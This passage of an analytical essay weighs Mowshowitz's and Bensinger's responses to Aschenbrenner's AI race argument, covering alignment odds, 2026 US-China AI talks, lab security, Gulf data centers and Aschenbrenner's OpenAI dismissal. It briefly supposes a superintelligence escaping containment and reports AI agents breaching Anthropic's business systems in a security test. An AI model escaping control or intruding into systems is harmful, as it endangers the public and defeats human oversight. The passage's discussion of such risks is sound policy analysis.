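Mowshowitz compared this secrecy to *Dr. Strangelove*. He argued that if China steals the research, secrecy hasn't helped, and if China can't steal American secrets, it will lose the race anyway on Aschenbrenner's account. Secrecy would also destroy any chance of cooperation, and he wrote that even he would race against a country that kept such research secret. His argument leaves out that China might catch up through its own research, but secrecy looks even worse in that case. China would have a superintelligence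 without the best methods for controlling it, and Americans would be in danger too if it got loose.

### A worked example

Mowshowitz's estimates can be used to calculate roughly how much a lead improves the chance of a good outcome. He put the chance of solving alignment at about 40% with large resources and several years of margin, and about 10% with little time. Multiplying each by his 75% chance of success in phase two gives a 30% chance of a good outcome with the margin and 7.5% without it. If there is only a 50% chance that a country with the lead uses it for safety, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 19%.

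Mowshowitz did not do this multiplication, and he warned that his numbers are inconsistent with one another. The 7.5% is probably too high, because a country in a close race might not keep its superintelligences contained while it decided how to handle phase two. Assuming that the leader uses its margin half the time is not pessimistic either, since Mowshowitz gave at least a 70% chance that both governments would behave recklessly if the race looked close.

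On these figures, a well-spent lead makes a good outcome four times as likely, so Mowshowitz has good reason to want the extra time. Even with a well-spent lead, the plan still fails 70% of the time. The calculation also doesn't depend on how people get the time. A treaty that slowed both countries down for several years could be worth as much as an equally long American lead, and it wouldn't rely on one government choosing to stop while it was winning.

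### The case for a halt

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, shares many of Aschenbrenner's premises. He expects superintelligence within perhaps 5 to 15 years and thinks the labs need far better security. But he considers a controllable superintelligence much more speculative than superintelligence itself. To him, the technology resembles a doomsday device that will probably destroy whoever builds it, along with everyone else.

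Bensinger wants the United States to lead an international alliance that prohibits smarter-than-human AI until the science is radically different. If governments aren't ready for that, they could start by confining advanced AI development to a limited number of monitored computing clusters. The same rules would apply to every country that signed, with no exemptions for governments. The monitoring would make it possible to stop development later, even if nobody had yet agreed to do so.

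Aschenbrenner answers that no such agreement is attainable, and that it would be unstable if it were. Several critics replied that saying this helps make it true. Ngo thought a reckless race was far less inevitable than the essay suggested, because frightened leaders might realize they all faced the same danger. Sam Harsimony asked readers to imagine how much worse off the world would be if countries had started an arms race over solar power, and added that any competent official in Beijing would read the essay. Mowshowitz thinks the biggest risk in Aschenbrenner's approach, including his decision to publish, is that it could cause the crisis he wants to prevent.

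Aschenbrenner told Patel that he probably wouldn't be discussing espionage if the laboratories could already resist it, because he didn't want to wake up the Chinese government any further. That is a fair defense of warning people about security, but a weaker defense of telling both governments that cooperation is hopeless.

Mowshowitz is more open to Aschenbrenner's plan than Bensinger is. He would be thrilled to take it if he thought its answers to alignment and phase two had a 90% chance of working, and he would accept substantially lower odds. He also concedes that Aschenbrenner and Bensinger could each be right that the other's plan is impractical, in which case he thinks everyone probably dies unless there is a third option.

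### Computing power and diplomacy in late 2026

Mowshowitz argued in 2024 that China's most plausible advantage was in electricity, since America had better chips and laboratories. He thought that if electricity wasn't the limit, America would keep its advantage even if China stole many of its secrets. He put the chance of China or any other country becoming a serious rival at only about 50%, unless America chose to stop for years. The US government is still trying to protect its advantage in chips. It tightened export restrictions on advanced AI chips to China just before Trump and Xi met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

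During Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They planned to share testing methods and warn each other directly about serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) explained. Two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

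After that meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

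This is more cooperation than Aschenbrenner's pessimism would suggest, and it came without the overwhelming lead he considers necessary. But the announced agreements don't limit what either country can build, so they don't test his argument about breakout. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That fits Mowshowitz's suspicion that America would be the harder country to persuade. Xi's position is also easy to take while America restricts China's supply of advanced chips, because the country that is behind gains most if both slow down.

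## Laboratory security and the dismissal from OpenAI

An American lead over China would last only until China could copy the work behind it. Aschenbrenner thinks the AI laboratories made copying easy, and Mowshowitz agrees with him more fully on this than on anything else.

### Weights and secrets

Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both model weights and algorithmic secrets, but he thought the secrets were more urgent. He compared stealing the weights of a superintelligence to getting a replica of the atomic bomb. The weights of 2024 models worried him much less, and he asked Patel who would care if China stole GPT-4's. He still wanted to start protecting weights at once, because he expected AGI by 2027 and thought keeping out Chinese intelligence would take far more than a few access controls.

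Aschenbrenner argued that the laboratories' secrets were already worth stealing. At the rate of progress he estimated, two years of unpublished improvements gave as much advantage as a cluster ten times as large, and a rival that stole them would get that advantage without building anything. He also thought the laboratories were running out of text to train on and needed a new method, probably one in which models learn by trial and error. He said China would be stuck if it couldn't steal that method.

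Patel doubted this, arguing that if the idea is simple enough to fit on a napkin, Chinese researchers could think of it too, and if it depends on the intuition of a few brilliant people, stolen code won't contain it. Aschenbrenner replied that much of the value lies in details that look obvious only afterwards. He expected China to master the large-scale engineering unaided, but when Patel asked why it couldn't work out the new method as well, he said he didn't know. He then described how German physicists working on an atomic bomb had wrongly concluded that graphite wouldn't work in a reactor, so they relied on heavy water. Fermi found that graphite did work, but his colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and the Germans never found out.

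Events have since contradicted Aschenbrenner's expectation that China would need years to reinvent secret training methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by trial and error to reason at length, and kept the details of its training secret. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its method. Many people called it a "Sputnik moment", as Goldman recalls in a profile of Aschenbrenner for Fortune (2025). OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' answers, but that does not require breaking into a laboratory.

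Mowshowitz had already suspected that Aschenbrenner overrated the algorithms of 2024. In the follow-up, he gave only a 45% chance that they would prove important to future systems, though he thought it much more likely if the rest of Aschenbrenner's forecast was right. He also suspected that Aschenbrenner underrated the weights of 2024. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he argued that a thief could use GPT-4's weights for research and for training other models, and make a lot of money from them. That summer, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said the theft of her company's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful to society, according to a New York Times story carried by The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Both could be right, since a stolen model can help a competitor without endangering the public.

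### Who should secure the laboratories

Google DeepMind had published a scale of security levels from zero to four, with four meaning resistance to attack by a state. Aschenbrenner says DeepMind rated itself zero, and he thought Google probably had the best security of any AI laboratory. He expects that laboratories will eventually need computers cut off from outside networks, guards, vetted hardware, monitoring of everything employees do and staff with security clearances, and that no private company could arrange all of this alone.

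Mowshowitz isn't a security expert and doesn't claim to know how much security the laboratories needed in 2024, but he thought there was a 95% chance that what they had was inadequate. He wrote that they had admitted this and weren't trying to stop states. He assigned most of the other 5% to the possibility that their security was secretly good and they were under orders to hide it.

Mowshowitz gave an 85% chance that the government must help the laboratories with security and a 95% chance that it must insist on it. He was less sure about the help because a fast-moving company might be able to protect itself if it wanted to badly enough, though he saw no sign that any company would do so on its own. A laboratory that slows down for security may fall behind its rivals, and rules that applied to every laboratory would remove that excuse.

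Mowshowitz's case for better security doesn't depend on short timelines, because he thought the laboratories' defenses were too weak even for ordinary commercial threats. If AGI is close, he argued, weak security also undermines the case for racing, because there is no point in America speeding up its software research while China can steal the results. Theft would also eliminate the safety margin that Aschenbrenner hopes to use for alignment.

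Laboratories could also lose some of their researchers if they adopt strict security. American law forbids OpenAI to turn people away because of their nationality, and policy researchers told the Times that excluding foreign talent could seriously slow American AI. Mowshowitz wants the United States to recruit Chinese researchers who would rather not work for the Communist Party, and he criticizes Aschenbrenner for leaving immigration out of his plans. A laboratory that required security clearances would have difficulty employing many of those researchers.

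### Data centers in the Gulf

Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner both want the largest data centers in America or allied democracies. Mowshowitz put his agreement at 90%. Aschenbrenner's main worry in 2024 was the United Arab Emirates, where some companies hoped to build with Gulf money. He thought a host government could steal the model weights, perhaps pass them to China, or seize the machines. If Middle Eastern dictatorships hosted a quarter of the computing power and seized it, America's advantage over them would be only three to one. If America had the 100 million automated researchers he estimated, the other side would have about 33 million, which he thought might be enough to design terrible biological weapons. Even a host that stole nothing would gain influence over the companies that depended on it.

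Defenders of these projects usually argue that Gulf states will turn to China if America refuses them. Aschenbrenner sees some merit in this argument, and would offer the Gulf states AI products and older models while keeping AGI development among democracies. Mowshowitz is less convinced. He argues that China also knows data centers in the Emirates aren't secure, and that it would have to fill them with Chinese chips it could just as well use at home.

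The United States has since moved in the opposite direction. In *Introducing Stargate UAE* (2025), OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and the campus housing the cluster was planned to reach five gigawatts. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department cleared G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

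The one-gigawatt cluster is a tenth of the size that Aschenbrenner associates with AGI, but the full campus would be half of the AGI size. American operators and export conditions reduce the risk of theft but can't remove it, because a data center needs a copy of a model's weights to run it, even if only to answer customers' questions. The conditions also do little to prevent seizure, since the buildings are on Emirati soil.

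### The alleged bidding war

Aschenbrenner gave Patel another reason to distrust the argument about China. He had heard from several people that OpenAI's leaders once planned to fund and sell AGI by starting a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. His account was secondhand, since the plan dated from before his time at the company and he hadn't seen the memo that supposedly described it.

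Mowshowitz said he hadn't heard any denials, but warned against overreacting, because people in brainstorming sessions often suggest things they would never do. He thought it would be far more serious if the idea had reached a memo that many employees saw.

Better evidence appeared in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Former employees and documents from the time described a "countries plan" to play world powers against one another for funding, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other* (2026). Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at its rival Anthropic, said the idea was to make it dangerous for a country not to pay. The New Yorker reported that executives liked the plan and dropped it after employees talked of quitting.

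OpenAI called this description ridiculous and said people had only discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage cooperation between nations. Its president, Greg Brockman, whom the magazine named as the source of the idea, said he hadn't been serious. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16: A History and a Proposal* (2026), found the reporting well documented and concluded that the company had taken the plan rather seriously. The discussions therefore seem to have happened, and the dispute is about how far they went. The magazine reported that executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor, but its reporting doesn't show that OpenAI offered AGI to any government.

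### Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal

Mowshowitz left the dismissal out of his reply to the interview and covered it later that month in *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* (2024). He relied mainly on what Aschenbrenner had told Patel.

By that account, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo in 2023 that called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident at the company, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed OpenAI's leadership about security, and the leadership was unhappy with him. Human resources gave him an official warning, and someone there told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He concedes that he could have been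 more diplomatic.

In the spring of 2024 an OpenAI lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about AGI, security and the government's role. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who hadn't signed a letter calling for the board to resign.

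OpenAI then searched Aschenbrenner's files and found a document on safety and security planning that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He says employees often did this, and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had already said publicly that it wanted to solve alignment within four years, as Transformer noted in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* (2024).

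Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI explicitly gave the memo as its reason for firing him instead of warning him. He was about to qualify for equity worth close to a million dollars. The company offered it to him anyway if he signed an exit agreement, but he refused because he wanted to be free to speak.

### OpenAI's reply and the evidence

OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (2024) reported that the company had also dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, but the publication couldn't establish what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he couldn't at first remember who had received the document. He says it also objected to how he discussed policy with outsiders, including his view that AGI would become a government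 project.

OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. In a fuller version of the statement quoted by CryptoSlate, she disputed his description of OpenAI's security, including his account of an incident that she said the company had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined.

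She was probably talking about a different incident from the one he meant. The Times had revealed that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details from employees' discussions of its technology. Executives told staff that April but not the public, because the hacker hadn't stolen any information about customers or partners. Aschenbrenner joined later in 2023, after the company had formed the superalignment team, so this breach is unlikely to be the one that happened a few weeks after his memo. A footnote to Patel's transcript also corrects an earlier link to the wrong incident. The incident that prompted Aschenbrenner to go to the board remains unidentified.

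Mowshowitz wrote that if Aschenbrenner's story was true and complete, OpenAI had punished a whistleblower and used the leak as a pretext. He reminded readers that they had heard only one side, but he gave weight to the company's silence, writing twice that he had seen no denials. OpenAI denied the central claim that summer to Business Insider and the Times, so that part of his reasoning no longer holds. Its earlier silence was weak evidence anyway, because companies often avoid discussing why they fired someone.

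He also argued that if this document was the worst OpenAI could find, Aschenbrenner must have been more careful than the typical employee. Former colleagues gave Goldman a more mixed account. Several said that Aschenbrenner had told the head of another AI company at a party how many advanced chips OpenAI had. Both men deny it, and the alleged remark had nothing to do with his dismissal.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he raised security concerns internally and that the company later fired him, citing a leak. The only evidence for the HR warning, the questions about loyalty and the explanation he says he received at the end is his own account. OpenAI hasn't published the document or its findings, so outsiders have only its word that the memo played no part in the firing. Aschenbrenner's account is more credible because it is detailed and includes some of the company's complaints against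 him, but outsiders can't tell from it how sensitive the document was.

### Thefts and break-ins

The case for better security holds whoever is right about the dismissal. The hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 didn't reach the systems where it builds its models, but did get employees' conversations about how the technology worked, which is the kind of information Aschenbrenner wanted to protect first. OpenAI's executives decided on their own that the breach didn't threaten national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual. The company didn't inform the FBI, and the public learned of the breach more than a year later.

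Two incidents in October 2026 raised similar worries. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but said Cathedral had overstated the risk, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

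Neither incident is known to have exposed model weights. Anthropic said the intruders hadn't reached its weights or source code, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. Still, if a startup could get into a leading laboratory's business systems within a day, an intelligence service probably could too, though reaching the weights may be much harder.

The clearest case of theft for a foreign state involves Google. Aschenbrenner had told Patel about an engineer who got AI code past the company's monitoring by copying it into Apple's Notes app and saving it as a PDF. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets to benefit China. The files were mostly about the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers. The case shows that one employee with simple tools could get past the monitoring at a company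 that Aschenbrenner considered better protected than its rivals. The verdict doesn't show that Chinese intelligence directed Ding or that China obtained a finished model.

These cases support Mowshowitz's view that security needed to improve, though they can't confirm a figure as high as 95%. A successful theft of weights might never become public, so the lack of a known case is only slightly reassuring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since announced that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. Anthropic made that decision itself, whereas Mowshowitz had argued that laboratories shouldn't decide for themselves how secure to be.
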